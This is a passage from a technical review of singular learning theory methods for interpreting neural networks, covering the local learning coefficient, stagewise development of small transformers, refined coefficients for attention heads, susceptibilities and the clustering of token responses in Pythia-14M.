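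Researchers first looked for such transitions in a toy model of superposition, a very small network that must store more features than it has dimensions and then reconstruct them. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* found that both Bayesian learning and gradient training moved quickly from one way of encoding the features to another. The loss fell in steps while the LLC rose in steps.

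*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* uses the same trade-off to explain why a solution can appear and then disappear. Transformers trained on an intermediate variety of regression tasks first learned a general method, ridge regression, and later replaced it with a solution specialised to the training tasks. LLC estimates supported the proposed explanation that the specialised solution has a lower loss but is more complex, so training favours it only later.

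The formula for F describes how F changes as the number of examples grows, whereas a network in training takes more steps on its data. Cullen and colleagues distinguish the two in their study of grokking, where the dataset is fixed. They use the LLC to determine whether Bayesian theory favours the memorising or the generalising solution, and treat the timing of the switch as a matter of training dynamics. In their experiments, the LLC curve tracked the onset of generalisation, even though they estimated it from the training data alone.

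### Stages in the training of small transformers

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) used the LLC to divide training into stages without deciding beforehand what the network should be learning. They estimated the LLC at many checkpoints, smoothed the curve lightly and placed a boundary wherever it was nearly level. They looked for changes in behaviour and internal structure only after setting these boundaries.

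Their language model had two layers of attention heads, no MLPs and about 3 million weights. They trained it on part of the Pile for 50,000 steps and found five stages:

| Stage | Training steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What developed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Predictions from the current token alone |
| 2 | 900 to 6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Common phrases of three or four tokens, use of position |
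| 3 | 6,500 to 8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads |
| 4 | 8,500 to 17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads |
| 5 | 17,000 to 50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | No major change found |

Separate measurements support the last column. Near the end of stage 1, the network's predictions came closest to the statistics of adjacent token pairs. During stage 2, setting the position information to zero began to raise the loss. The heads that later formed the induction circuit also began writing to and reading from shared parts of the residual stream in stage 2, before the predictions showed any sign of induction. The previous-token heads continued to strengthen in stage 4, so the stage boundaries do not cleanly separate the two halves of the circuit.

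The five changes in the LLC add up to about 58, whereas half the number of weights is 1.5 million. This gap does not measure degeneracy alone, because the quadratic formula shows that weakly curved directions also contribute little at realistic settings.

The second transformer, with about 50,000 weights, learned linear regression from examples in its input. Each input sequence contained pairs of points that followed a hidden linear rule with some noise, and the network had to predict the next value. In the first 1,000 steps, it learned to ignore the examples and predict values near zero, the best guess without them. From step 1,000 to 40,000, it learned to use the examples, and the LLC rose by 149.

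Between steps 40,000 and 320,000, the loss fell by only 0.12, but the LLC fell by about 56. During this time, the network became worse at handling unusually large inputs, and many weights in its final normalisation layer went to zero. Its prediction came to depend on only a handful of dimensions, so many other weights stopped affecting the output. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that this collapse explains part of the fall in the LLC.

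The evidence for stages has limits. The network changes continually, so a search with many behavioural measurements is likely to find some change in most intervals. Hoogland and colleagues call their result suggestive and leave the causal link between degeneracy and development to future work. They found similar divisions in repeated runs, but a follow-up study of the language model found no stage of falling LLC in some runs. The fall in stage 3 may therefore be specific to certain runs, and its cause remains unclear.

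### Compressing a network

A network that tolerates large changes in its weights should also tolerate having them stored less precisely. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, turn this intuition into a theorem. A sender transmits a model at limited precision, followed by n data points encoded with the help of the model's predictions. Compared with an ideal code that uses the true data distribution, the best precision leads to an excess length of about

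λ log n − (m − 1) log log n.

In a model without degeneracy, λ is d/2 and each weight adds ½ log n to the description length. With a million data points and 1,000 weights, the total is about 10,000 bits. If the LLC is 100 instead of 500, the total is about 2,000 bits. The theorem assumes that the data are independent and that the model can represent their distribution exactly. Language models trained on text do not meet these assumptions.

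Urdshals and colleagues experimented on Pythia, a family of language models with published checkpoints from throughout training, at sizes up to 6.9 billion weights. They chose a tolerable rise in loss and measured how far they could compress each model before exceeding it. One method, quantization, stores each weight with fewer bits. Another, factorization, replaces a weight matrix with a product of smaller ones. Models with higher LLC estimates were generally less compressible. For quantization, compressibility in bits varied linearly with the estimate over a large part of training.

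Comparing LLC estimates with compressibility is one of the more useful checks on those estimates at this scale, because nobody knows the true LLC of these models. Measuring compressibility involves no Langevin sampling, so the two measurements are unlikely to share a sampling error. However, both change during training, so they can correlate across checkpoints from one run simply because each has a trend. The results support using the LLC to compare how much precision networks need, but do not identify what a network stores with that precision.

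### The refined LLC

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, narrow the measurement in two ways. They vary only one component's weights, holding the rest at their trained values, and they can also replace the training data with another dataset. The samples then come from a local posterior over that component's weights, with the loss computed on the chosen data, and the estimate is nβ times the average rise in that loss. In practice, the sampler computes its usual update but applies it only to the chosen weights.

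Refined LLCs do not add up to the LLC of the whole network. If the loss is (u + v)², each weight alone has an LLC of 1/2, and the two together also have an LLC of 1/2, so the sum of the parts is too high. If the loss is u²v², each weight alone has an LLC of 0 at the origin, but the two together have an LLC of 1/2, so the sum is too low. A head with a low refined LLC may therefore still matter in combination with others.

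Changing the dataset also makes it less plausible that the checkpoint is a local minimum of the loss on the chosen data with respect to the component's weights, as the definition requires. A network trained on mixed text has usually not minimised its loss on computer code alone, so some small change to a head could well improve the network's predictions on code.

### How the heads separate during training

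Wang and colleagues studied the same training run of the language model with five stages. The model has eight attention heads in each layer. To classify the heads without using the LLC, they replaced each head's output with its average, found the 1,000 tokens, out of 100,000 samples, whose loss rose most, and examined which positions each head attended to. They identified two previous-token heads, one head that attends mainly to the current token, two induction heads and eleven "multigram" heads.

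A multigram is a common sequence of tokens, which may have other tokens between them. Examples include "Chamber of Commerce", "prevent … from", and pairs of opening and closing brackets.

The refined LLCs of the heads were similar at the start of training, then diverged. Heads of the same type tended to have curves with similar heights, shapes and turning points, and a standard clustering algorithm largely recovered the types. Among the second-layer heads, those with high final values predicted many different memorised phrases, while induction heads and bracket-matching heads had lower values. This fits the interpretation of the LLC as a description length, since the rule "find the previous occurrence and copy what followed it" is shorter than a long list of phrases.

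Wang and colleagues chose the number of clusters by looking at the plots, because each layer has only eight curves and the usual scores for choosing the number did not work well. In the first layer, dividing the heads into two clusters put one multigram head with the previous-token and current-token heads. The clusters fitted to the original run mostly carried over to three further runs, which is stronger evidence for the clustering. But in one of these runs a previous-token head fell into the wrong cluster, and in another the current-token head did not stand out. Some runs also developed only one induction head.

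The two induction heads had nearly equal refined LLCs on the Pile at the end of training, but on code from GitHub, one had a much higher value than the other. Wang and colleagues predicted that this head had specialised in patterns common in code. When they ablated it, the tokens whose predictions worsened most tended to involve punctuation and special characters, more so than when they ablated the other head. The GitHub curves also suggested that the heads formed several thousand steps apart, and ablations at different points in training supported this.

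Simpler measures gave some of the same results. The trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of the curvatures in all directions, showed some stage boundaries and partly separated the head types. It was noisier, did not show the boundary between stages 2 and 3, and gave inconclusive results on code. The final ranking of the heads by refined LLC closely resembled their ranking by one form of ablation and was similar to their ranking by Hessian trace.

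Some of that resemblance follows from the settings. Wang and colleagues used nβ = 30 and γ = 200, so by the quadratic formula a direction with curvature 1 contributes about 0.065 instead of 0.5. When the curvatures are well below γ/(nβ) (about 6.7 here), the formula reduces to nβ/(2γ) times the Hessian trace. One method uses second derivatives at the checkpoint and the other uses losses at many nearby points, so their agreement helps rule out numerical error, but it is weaker evidence that the sampler has measured higher-order degeneracy.

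### The multigram circuit

Wang and colleagues also used the refined LLC to search for a circuit they had not known about. A one-layer transformer can predict simple multigrams but cannot combine heads from different layers, so they trained one and used its predictions, instead of the actual next tokens, as the target when measuring the larger model. This refined LLC indicates how much precision each head needs to reproduce the simpler model's predictions.

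Early in training, the values measured against the simpler model were similar to the ordinary ones, but from around stage 3 they fell relative to the ordinary values. The fall was unsurprising for previous-token and induction heads, which take on new roles. It was also large for first-layer multigram heads, even though ablation indicated that they were involved in predicting multigrams throughout training. Wang and colleagues hypothesised that these heads stopped predicting some simple phrases and began supplying information to second-layer multigram heads.

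They tested this hypothesis in several ways, including by comparing ablations at step 8,500 with ablations at the end of training. A first-layer head that initially helped complete words such as "Fitzgerald" and "transient" was later involved in matching brackets. Phrases ending in "ago" depended on a first-layer head at step 8,500 but on a second-layer head by the end.

A more direct test was path patching, which alters the information passing along one route and leaves the others intact. The researchers ablated the first-layer multigram heads, saved the output of a second-layer head that closes brackets, and inserted only that output into an otherwise normal run. On synthetic sentences with nested brackets, the loss rose, and the effect appeared at about the predicted point in training. When the brackets were not nested, the effect was small by the end of training. This suggests that the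 second-layer head relies on the first-layer multigram heads to close nested brackets but can close a simple pair mostly without them.

A third measurement, the K-composition score, is computed directly from the weights. It indicates how strongly a later head's key matrix reads from the part of the residual stream that an earlier head writes to. Between the two groups of multigram heads, this score fell in stage 2 and rose again in stage 4. The scores for different pairs of heads changed in close coordination. Wang and colleagues refer to the two groups collectively as the multigram circuit.

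The refined LLC was a clue to where and when to look. The first-layer values could also have fallen because those heads had forgotten phrases or because other heads had made them redundant. Path patching provided the evidence that information passes from one group to the other, but only for one bracket-matching head. The case for a circuit spanning all the multigram heads depends more on the composition scores.

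### Different mechanisms with the same coefficient

An LLC of 1/2 can come from one quadratic direction, two separate quartic directions, or the product u²v². The coefficient alone cannot distinguish these shapes, although the weights depend on one another very differently in each. Similarly, equal LLCs in a network don't show which weights have to change together or which predictions get worse when they do.

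The two induction heads illustrate the problem. Their values on the Pile were nearly equal, even though the heads are used on different kinds of text. The researchers found the difference only because they thought to measure the heads on code as well. The current-token head is a harder case, because Wang and colleagues could still not determine what it does, even though its refined LLC follows a distinctive curve in the original run and its connections to the second-layer multigram heads strengthen sharply before weakening again. Averaging the loss over a dataset combines the effects on all its tokens, so a head that matters greatly for a few predictions can have the same refined LLC as one that matters slightly for many.

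## Susceptibilities: how a component responds to a change in the data

At the end of training, the two induction heads had nearly equal refined LLCs on general text but different ones on code. A susceptibility gives a finer comparison. It measures how fast the posterior average of an observable would change if a very small amount of one dataset were added to another, rather than replacing it. Susceptibilities can be computed for a whole dataset or a single token, so they can separate predictions that a refined LLC averages together. Baker and colleagues developed the method for neural networks in *Structural Inference* (ICLR 2026).

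### From a mixture of datasets to a covariance

Let q be the distribution of the training data and q′ the distribution of another dataset, such as computer code. Mixing in a fraction h of the second gives

q_h = (1 − h) q + h q′.

The population loss is an average over the data, so it mixes in the same proportions:

L^h(w) = L(w) + h ΔL(w), with ΔL(w) = L′(w) − L(w).

Here L′ is the average loss on the new dataset. ΔL is low for weights that do comparatively well on the new data.

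Replacing L with L^h in the local posterior multiplies the density at w by exp(−nβh ΔL(w)), apart from a constant. Write ⟨φ⟩ for the average of an observable φ under the original posterior and ⟨φ⟩_h for its average under the shifted one. Then

⟨φ⟩_h = ⟨φ exp(−nβh ΔL)⟩ / ⟨exp(−nβh ΔL)⟩.

Both averages on the right use the original posterior. For small h, the exponential is approximately 1 − nβh ΔL. The numerator becomes ⟨φ⟩ − nβh⟨φ ΔL⟩, and the denominator becomes 1 − nβh⟨ΔL⟩. Dividing one by the other and keeping only terms of first order in h leaves

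⟨φ⟩_h ≈ ⟨φ⟩ − nβh ( ⟨φ ΔL⟩ − ⟨φ⟩⟨ΔL⟩ ).

The expression in brackets is the covariance of φ and ΔL. Baker and colleagues define the susceptibility χ as the derivative of ⟨φ⟩_h at h = 0, divided by nβ, so

χ = −Cov[φ, ΔL].

The shifted posterior gives more probability to weights that do well on the new data and less to weights that do badly. The samples from the original posterior already contain both kinds, so there is no need to train a network on the mixture, or even to sample weights for it.

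Suppose a sampler has drawn four settings of the weights, with φ = 0, 1, 2, 3 and ΔL = −1, 0, 0, 1. The means are 1.5 and 0, and the mean of the products is 0.75, so the covariance is 0.75 and χ = −0.75. Reweighting the draws directly gives the same answer. With nβh = 0.1, the reweighting factors are about 1.105, 1, 1 and 0.905, and the average of φ falls from 1.5 to about 1.425, a change of about 0.1 times χ.

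The approximation fails for larger shifts. With nβ = 30, a mixture containing 10 percent new data has nβh = 3. The formula then predicts an average φ of −0.75, although φ is not negative in any draw. Exact reweighting gives 0.14.

Physicists use the same identity to predict how a magnet will respond to an outside field from how it fluctuates when no field is applied. They often call it the fluctuation–dissipation theorem, though *Patterning in Practice* uses the more exact name "static fluctuation–response relation". Elliott and Murfet also trace it to Bayesian statistics, where statisticians have used it since the 1990s to measure how strongly a result depends on individual observations.

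Susceptibilities measure how the posterior responds to a change in the data, and continued training could change the network differently. In *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, Truong (2026) measured how small transformers responded to continued training after a temporary increase in weight decay, which pulls weights toward zero. Truong ran three continuations from each checkpoint and found that, over 500 steps, differences between checkpoints clearly exceeded the variation between repeats. Truong points out that susceptibilities can't provide this comparison because they involve no continued training.

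### The observable for one component

The derivation allows any observable. In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026), for example, φ is always the loss on some dataset. Baker and colleagues' observable for a single component can be written exactly by splitting the weights into w = (u, v), where v contains the component's weights and u all the others:

φ_C(w) = δ(u − u*) [L(w) − L(w*)].

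The factor δ(u − u*), a Dirac delta, restricts averages to settings where every weight outside the component has its trained value. Samples from the full posterior almost never meet this condition, so each component needs its own chain, as it does for the refined LLC.

The refined LLC is nβ times the average of φ_C in that chain, so the susceptibility is related to how fast the refined LLC changes as the data shift. The two differ because a refined LLC on shifted data averages the shifted loss, while φ_C keeps the original loss.

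The delta also makes the estimator a hybrid of two chains:

χ̂ = −⟨φ ΔL⟩_C + ⟨φ⟩_C ⟨ΔL⟩_full.

The subscript C marks averages over the component's chain, where φ is simply the rise in loss. The last average comes from a chain in which all weights move, because the normalising constant of the full posterior also changes when the data shift. Rearranging the terms gives

χ̂ = −Cov_C[φ, ΔL] + ⟨φ⟩_C ( ⟨ΔL⟩_full − ⟨ΔL⟩_C ).

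The estimate is a covariance within the component's chain plus a baseline that depends on the whole network. It omits a factor that is hard to compute, the posterior density at the trained values of the other weights. Elliott and Murfet show that this factor is the same for all data points, so it cancels when we divide each component's values by their standard deviation.

### One token at a time

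If q′ consists of a single example z, then ΔL becomes ℓ_z − L. The result is the per-token susceptibility,

χ_z = −Cov[φ_C, ℓ_z − L],

which Baker and colleagues estimate with the same two chains. Averaging it over the tokens of any dataset gives the susceptibility to that dataset. Averaging it over the training distribution gives zero, since mixing the training data with itself changes nothing.

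Baker and colleagues checked the first property on their small language model. Because they computed susceptibilities to whole datasets using mixtures with 10 percent new data, the averages of the per-token values should be ten times the dataset values. The fitted slope was 9.79, with a correlation of 0.958.

A component's response to a dataset can be small even when its responses to the tokens are large, because positive and negative responses can cancel. Web pages from Common Crawl make up about 18 percent of the Pile, and the heads responded little to adding more of them. For one head, the positive responses to a sample of these tokens added up to about 128,000 and the negative ones to about −130,000. On code from GitHub, the totals were about 172,000 and −145,000, so the net response was much larger.

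Per-token values also help explain why a head reacts to a dataset. One previous-token head had an unusually negative susceptibility to GitHub code. The space token, which is common in code, contributed most. The head reacted more strongly to spaces than another first-layer head did, and this explained about a third of the difference between their total negative responses.

Comparing the size of responses across datasets is risky. If one dataset differs more from the training data than another, adding the same fraction of it is a larger change.

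### Expression and suppression

Baker and colleagues standardize each head's per-token susceptibilities before interpreting their sign, subtracting the head's mean over the sampled tokens and dividing by the standard deviation. A negative value means that changes to the head that raise the overall loss tend to make the token less likely. One would expect this if the head helps predict the token, so they say the head expresses it. A positive value means that such changes tend to make the token more likely, and they say the head suppresses it.

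The sign of a susceptibility can depend on context. For one first-layer head, the word "to" in scientific papers had positive values in ordinary English sentences and negative values inside the typesetting command for an arrow. For one of the induction heads, the slash in posts on the forum Hacker News had positive values in web addresses and negative values between alternatives, as in "either/or".

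Suppression is plausible, since earlier research had found heads that oppose copying, including one in the language model GPT-2 small. But subtracting the mean makes the sign relative to the average token, which weakens this interpretation.

Consider a component with a single weight w, trained to w = 0, and four equally common tokens. Apart from constants, their losses near the checkpoint are 2w², 0, w and −w, so the average loss is ½w². Changing w has no effect on the second token, and raising it makes the third less likely and the fourth more likely. Let v be the variance of ½w² under a posterior symmetric around zero. The first token then has a susceptibility of −3v, and each of the other three has +v. Under the sign rule, the weight expresses the first token and suppresses the other three, even though it affects those three differently. Its effects on the third and fourth tokens disappear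 from the covariance because the overall loss rises equally whether w increases or decreases.

Elliott and Murfet derive the general rule for losses without degeneracy. To leading order, the susceptibility of the overall loss depends on how sharply a token's loss curves, compared with the average. The slope of the token's loss matters only if the overall loss is asymmetric, with nonzero third derivatives. Curvature alone can give tokens different susceptibilities, as in the four-token example, where the overall loss is exactly quadratic. The structured responses in Baker and colleagues' experiment are therefore not direct evidence of nonzero third derivatives. Elliott and Murfet conclude that they are, after setting the curvature part aside because it averages to zero over the training data.

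### The response matrix

The susceptibilities form a response matrix, with one row per token or dataset and one column per component. Elliott and Murfet illustrate the idea with the Ising model, a grid of small magnets that point up or down and tend to align with their neighbours. They divided a 20-by-20 grid with a wall that had one gap, chose a magnet in the left half as a probe, and computed its covariance with the total magnetisation of each half.

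At intermediate temperatures, the covariance with the left half could be 25 times larger or more, enough to tell which side the probe was on without seeing the grid. In a second experiment with six probes and three regions, the matrix also showed that two of the regions interacted only through the third. But near the temperature at which long-range order appears, the two halves in the first experiment responded almost equally. Temperature corresponds to nβ in a network, so a poor choice of nβ could hide a real division.

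Baker and colleagues expect structure in a network's response matrix because data contain recurring patterns, such as repeated phrases and matching brackets. Suppose each head responds to each pattern with a fixed strength. Its response to a new dataset is then the sum, over all patterns, of that strength times how much more common the pattern is in the new data. If only a few patterns matter, the columns of the matrix are all combinations of a few underlying columns. Nobody can list every pattern in real text, so the researchers use principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the weighting of the heads along which the tokens differ most, then the weighting that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. Each weighting may mix several patterns.

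### Finding the induction circuit

Baker and colleagues applied PCA to the same kind of two-layer, 3-million-weight transformer as in the LLC experiments. They sampled 20,000 tokens from each of more than a dozen datasets, including patents, court opinions, emails and code, and computed a susceptibility for every token and head. They used plain SGLD with nβ = 30, γ = 300 and a step size of 0.001, and ran four chains of only 100 draws each.

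For each layer separately, they standardized the columns and computed the principal components, PC1 to PC3:

| | Share of variance, first layer | Share of variance, second layer | Contrast between tokens | Contrast between heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC1 | 95.34% | 99.14% | Word endings, induction patterns and closing brackets against word starts and spaces | None; all heads respond alike |
| PC2 | 1.83% | 0.39% | Word endings against induction patterns | The induction circuit against the other heads |
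| PC3 | 0.73% | 0.11% | Closing brackets at one end | Partly separates heads involved in matching brackets |

Baker and colleagues interpret PC1 as word segmentation, the division of a stream of tokens into words. Their main result is PC2, in which only five heads had positive weights: the two induction heads in the second layer, and the two previous-token heads and the current-token head in the first. Earlier work had used ablation and other measurements to assign all five to the induction circuit. Baker and colleagues conclude that these heads express induction patterns and the remaining heads suppress them, and that the roles are reversed for word endings.

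PC3 is harder to interpret. Five heads had positive weights, and ablation had already linked three of them to bracket matching. A fourth seems to specialise in verbs with particles and other paired patterns, which might loosely count as brackets.

### How much rests on the small remainder

Everything that distinguishes the induction circuit lies in the variance outside PC1, which is 4.66 percent of the total in the first layer and 0.86 percent in the second. If all pairs of heads in a layer are equally correlated, the PC1 shares correspond to correlations of about 0.95 and 0.99. In the second layer, the standard deviation across tokens is about 16 times as large along PC1 as along PC2.

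Part of PC1 may come from the estimator. For a given token, the full-chain average ⟨ΔL⟩_full is the same for every head. The estimator multiplies it by each head's average rise in loss, so the same pattern across tokens enters every column, along with any sampling error in ⟨ΔL⟩_full. Moving all 3 million weights could also change a token's loss much more than moving one head's weights. If so, PC1 would largely describe the network's overall sensitivity, and its uniformity would be weak evidence about whether the heads do similar work. One remedy is to subtract each token's average across components. *Towards Spectroscopy* (Elliott and Murfet, 2026), which groups tokens in the larger model Pythia-14M by their responses, includes this step.

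PC2 is unlikely to be an accident, even though it explains only a small share of the variance. The split appeared in all four networks that the researchers trained from different random starting points, although the circuit occupied different heads in each. They also repeated the analysis of the original network ten times with newly chosen tokens, and the results changed little. These repetitions reused the same chains, so they don't measure sampling error, but the researchers did have to sample each of the four networks separately.

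Chance is also an unlikely explanation. If PC1 weights all heads equally, PC2 must divide them into a positive and a negative group. There are 127 ways to divide eight heads into two groups, and in each layer PC2's division matched the known circuit.

Another analysis used susceptibilities to whole datasets for all sixteen heads at 29 points in training. Its first three principal components explained 85.78, 10.76 and 1.63 percent of the variance. The second contrasted a previous-token head with six second-layer heads that predict memorised phrases, and the third gave large weights to the induction heads. Differences between heads therefore account for more of the variance when training is included. This analysis is only a partial check, because dataset values are averages of per-token values, but it does not depend on the same small remainder.

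PC2 supports a claim about heads relative to one another. On patent text, the susceptibilities of the six phrase-predicting heads shifted toward positive values for tokens that complete an induction pattern, and those of one induction head did too, though less strongly. Taken literally, the sign rule would mean that this induction head suppresses induction. The evidence for the circuit comes from the difference between the two groups of heads, and "expression" overstates it if the word refers to each head's response on its own.

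### Comparison with other measurements

Baker and colleagues compared per-token susceptibilities with two simpler quantities, the loss on each token and the change in that loss when a head's output is set to zero (ablation). The correlations were very small, including those between susceptibility and ablation for two heads on GitHub code and mathematics problems. In one court opinion, induction patterns stood out in the susceptibilities of a second-layer head but not in the other two measurements.

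The researchers take this as a sign that susceptibilities contain new information. It is fair to conclude that susceptibilities are not redundant with ablation, but this also means that ablation does not confirm the per-token values. Some disagreement is expected because ablation removes a head's entire output, while sampling makes small changes to its weights. A covariance with the overall loss can also miss a token whose prediction improves when the weights move in one direction and worsens when they move in the other. Ablation does support the result at a coarser level, since it helped identify the heads that PC2 later separated.

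Baker and colleagues also made a second comparison, with prediction and suppression neurons. Other researchers identify these neurons by multiplying a network's output weights by its final matrix, which shows directly which tokens a neuron makes more or less likely. If susceptibilities measured the same thing, tokens with negative values should be those that a head's output directly promotes. Baker and colleagues found almost no relationship for any head, and the weak trends were inconsistent in direction. Their "suppression" is therefore a different property from the suppression described in the earlier work.

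*Towards Spectroscopy* tested whether the shape of the posterior matters by replacing the local posterior with Gaussian noise of equal size in every direction and recomputing the susceptibilities of 32 components of Pythia-14M. The components' responses became so highly correlated that the components were harder to tell apart. This is good evidence for letting the loss determine the samples. By the same standard, however, the correlation of about 0.99 between heads in the small transformer is not encouraging. With γ = 300 and nβ = 30, that model's local posterior is also close to Gaussian noise of equal size across the directions where curvature is well below 10, which may be another reason why the heads responded so similarly.

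Computing costs limit how far researchers can check such results. The per-token calculations for the four small networks took 16 graphics processors about 50 hours each, mainly because every head needs its own chains. Baker and colleagues report that a single checkpoint costs about $2,000 for all 384 heads of a Pythia model with 410 million weights and $5,000 for one with 1.4 billion. They don't expect PCA alone to be enough for larger models, which learn more complex patterns.

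### What the estimators converge to

The definition of a susceptibility uses the population loss, but experiments use a finite dataset. Elliott and Murfet (2026), in *Linear Response Estimators for Singular Statistical Models*, prove that the difference between the estimate and the population value converges to zero in probability as nβ grows without bound and β approaches zero, even when the loss is degenerate. Setting β = 1/log n, for example, satisfies both requirements as n grows. Under a stronger condition on the size of the losses, the average error over possible datasets also goes to zero, so the estimator is asymptotically unbiased. These results concern the hybrid of two chains, without the factor that standardization removes.

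The theorems assume independent data, a bounded region of weights, and analytic losses, meaning that a power series describes each loss near every point. ReLU networks do not satisfy the last assumption, because their outputs have kinks. The theorems also assume relatively finite variance. For the component observable, this means that the average of g² is at most a constant times the absolute value of the average of g, where g is the change in one example's loss between the checkpoint and some other weights.

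This excludes some cases that matter for language models. Suppose the weights can move in a direction that improves some predictions and worsens others while the overall loss stays exactly the same. The average of g is then zero, but the average of g² is not, so no constant satisfies the condition. The theorems do allow flat directions along which no prediction changes, such as those from rescaling neurons.

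The susceptibility itself also shrinks as nβ grows. For losses without degeneracy, Elliott and Murfet show that covariances usually fall in proportion to 1/(nβ), and to 1/(nβ)² when one of the observables is the rise in loss. An estimator that always returned zero would therefore also converge to the right value in this limit. The final theorem concerns absolute error, so it does not guarantee that the estimate is accurate relative to the size of the response. The intermediate results are more informative because they compare the leading terms of the averages.

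The experiments are also far from the limit, because in the 3-million-weight transformer the localization term still outweighed the loss in every direction with curvature below 10. The theorems assume exact samples from the posterior, and Elliott and Murfet explicitly leave out the errors that SGLD adds through finite steps, short chains and correlated samples.

An estimate from a finite dataset also has an exact meaning without taking a limit. If the training loss gives example i slightly more weight, the posterior average of an observable φ changes at the rate −β Cov[φ, ℓ_i], with the covariance taken under the posterior for that same dataset. This identity holds even for degenerate losses and for models that cannot represent the true distribution. The estimate still requires accurate samples, and Baker and colleagues say that sampling quality is their method's main limitation. They write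 that the effect of the sampler's settings on susceptibilities "remains poorly understood".

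## Grouping tokens by the responses they cause

Each row of a response matrix belongs to one token in its context and contains one susceptibility for every component. For the token y after the context x, the row is the response vector

χ_xy = (χ_xy^(1), …, χ_xy^(H)),

where H is the number of components. Baker and colleagues compared the columns of the matrix to find heads that respond alike. One can also compare the rows. If two tokens have nearly the same vector, every measured component responds to them in nearly the same way, and the network may well predict them by similar means.

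Andrew Gordon and colleagues at Timaeus compared 780,000 such rows in *Towards Spectroscopy*. The title refers to spectroscopy in chemistry, where chemists shine light on a molecule and infer its structure from the frequencies it absorbs. Here the probe is a slight increase in how often one token appears in one context.

### Modes of the data

The idea that two tokens follow their contexts "for similar reasons" needs a definition that does not depend on the network. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* provides one. It arranges the probabilities q(y | x) in a matrix with one column per context and one row per possible next token, and weights each column by the square root of the context's frequency. Singular value decomposition then splits the matrix into a sum of simple patterns, called modes:

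q(y | x) = Σ_α s_α v_α(x) u_α(y).

Each mode α has a pattern of contexts v_α, a pattern of next tokens u_α, and a strength s_α, which is its singular value. The simplest mode comes from a context that is always followed by the same token, when that token follows no other context. This mode's strength is the square root of the context's frequency.

Another example in *Towards Spectroscopy* has three equally common contexts that end in a full stop. A capitalized word always follows the first, a newline always follows the second, and either may follow the third. If the two continuations of the third context are equally likely, the decomposition gives a shared mode of strength 0.71 and a contrast mode of strength 0.58. Their contributions add up to the probabilities:

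| Context | Next token | Shared mode | Contrast mode | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always a capital | Capital | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Always a capital | Newline | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Always a newline | Capital | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Always a newline | Newline | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Either | Capital | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either | Newline | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The ambiguous context has no weight in the contrast mode. This remains true when one continuation is more likely than the other.

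To connect the modes to a network, the researchers expand the loss on a single token using every combination of a context pattern α and a token pattern β. The coefficient is the token's propensity, s_αβ(xy) = v_α(x) u_β(y). Since covariances are linear, the response vector expands in the same way:

χ_xy = Σ_αβ s_αβ(xy) χ_αβ − χ̄.

Here χ_αβ is the network's response to one combination of patterns, and χ̄ is a constant vector that makes the average response over the data zero. The propensities depend only on the data. Tokens with sufficiently similar propensities therefore have similar response vectors, even if their text differs. Tokens that differ only in a pattern the network does not respond to also have similar vectors, so similar vectors do not imply similar propensities.

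The researchers propose that a cluster forms when many tokens have a large propensity for one mode, s_αα, and the network responds strongly to that mode. Their example shows that this can't be the whole explanation. A capital after the first context and a newline after the second have the same propensity for the shared mode. They also have the same propensity for the contrast mode, because the newline's two negative weights in that mode multiply to a positive number. The two pairs differ only in mixed terms, which combine the context pattern of one mode with the token pattern of another. Yet the language model in the study has several clusters of capitalized words after full stops and a separate cluster of newlines. The mixed terms must matter if the theory is to explain this separation.

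Nobody can compute the modes of natural text for long contexts, since this would require knowing the true probability of every continuation. The decomposition gives a reason to expect clusters, but the link between any particular cluster and a mode is still a hypothesis.

### Clustering the responses of Pythia-14M

The main experiment in *Towards Spectroscopy* (ICML 2026) used Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million weights. The researchers sampled 60,000 tokens in context from each of 13 subsets of the Pile, including code, patents, court opinions and emails. Each response vector had 32 entries, one for each component of the model. The paper describes the components as attention heads, but the model has only 24 heads, so the other eight are probably its six MLP layers and the two matrices that convert tokens to and from activations. The researchers sampled weights using SGLD with RMSProp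 preconditioning, nβ = 3 and γ = 300, and took 100 draws from each of four chains.

The researchers standardized each component's values and then subtracted each token's average across components, to remove the response that all components share. They found clusters as follows:

1. Connect each token to its 45 nearest neighbours, giving closer neighbours a larger weight.
2. Pick a random starting token and rank the others by how often a random walk from it visits them. The walk has a small chance of returning to the start at every step.
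3. Go down the ranking and find the point at which the tokens so far have the lowest conductance.
4. Keep this set if it has at least 20 tokens and is not almost everything the walk reached. Then start again from a token not yet visited.

Conductance is the share of a set's total connection weight that leads out of the set. If its tokens' connections have a total weight of 1,000, and 200 of that leads outside the set, the conductance is 0.2. Early walks usually start in a large, dense mass of tokens with no clear boundary. The algorithm discards these and later finds smaller groups around the edges.

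The algorithm found 510 clusters with an average of 976 tokens. If the clusters do not overlap, they contain about 64 percent of the sample. Some overlap is possible, because the published algorithm removes clustered tokens from the list of starting points but not from the graph. The clusters may also represent fewer than 510 different patterns. For example, two clusters have the same description, a row of tildes that separates comments on the forum Hacker News.

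### What the clusters separate and combine

Many clusters separate uses of the same token. An asterisk that means multiplication is in different clusters from one that marks italics. An opening parenthesis after a function name is in a different cluster from one before a multiple-choice option, and "00" in a time of day is in a different cluster from "00" in a hexadecimal number.

Other clusters combine different tokens with the same role. One contains the letters h, u, y, o and w when they are variables after a multiplication sign. Another contains "will", "must", "should" and "would" after a subject. Cluster sizes range from 60 tokens, in a cluster of dashes, to 7,071, in a cluster of prepositions.

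Sequences of clusters also follow the format of a document. Web pages have separate clusters for the opening bracket of a tag, its name, its attributes, its closing bracket, and the parts of the matching end tag. The researchers call such sequences networks of linked clusters. But the links come from the order of tokens in the text and are not evidence that information passes between particular components of the model.

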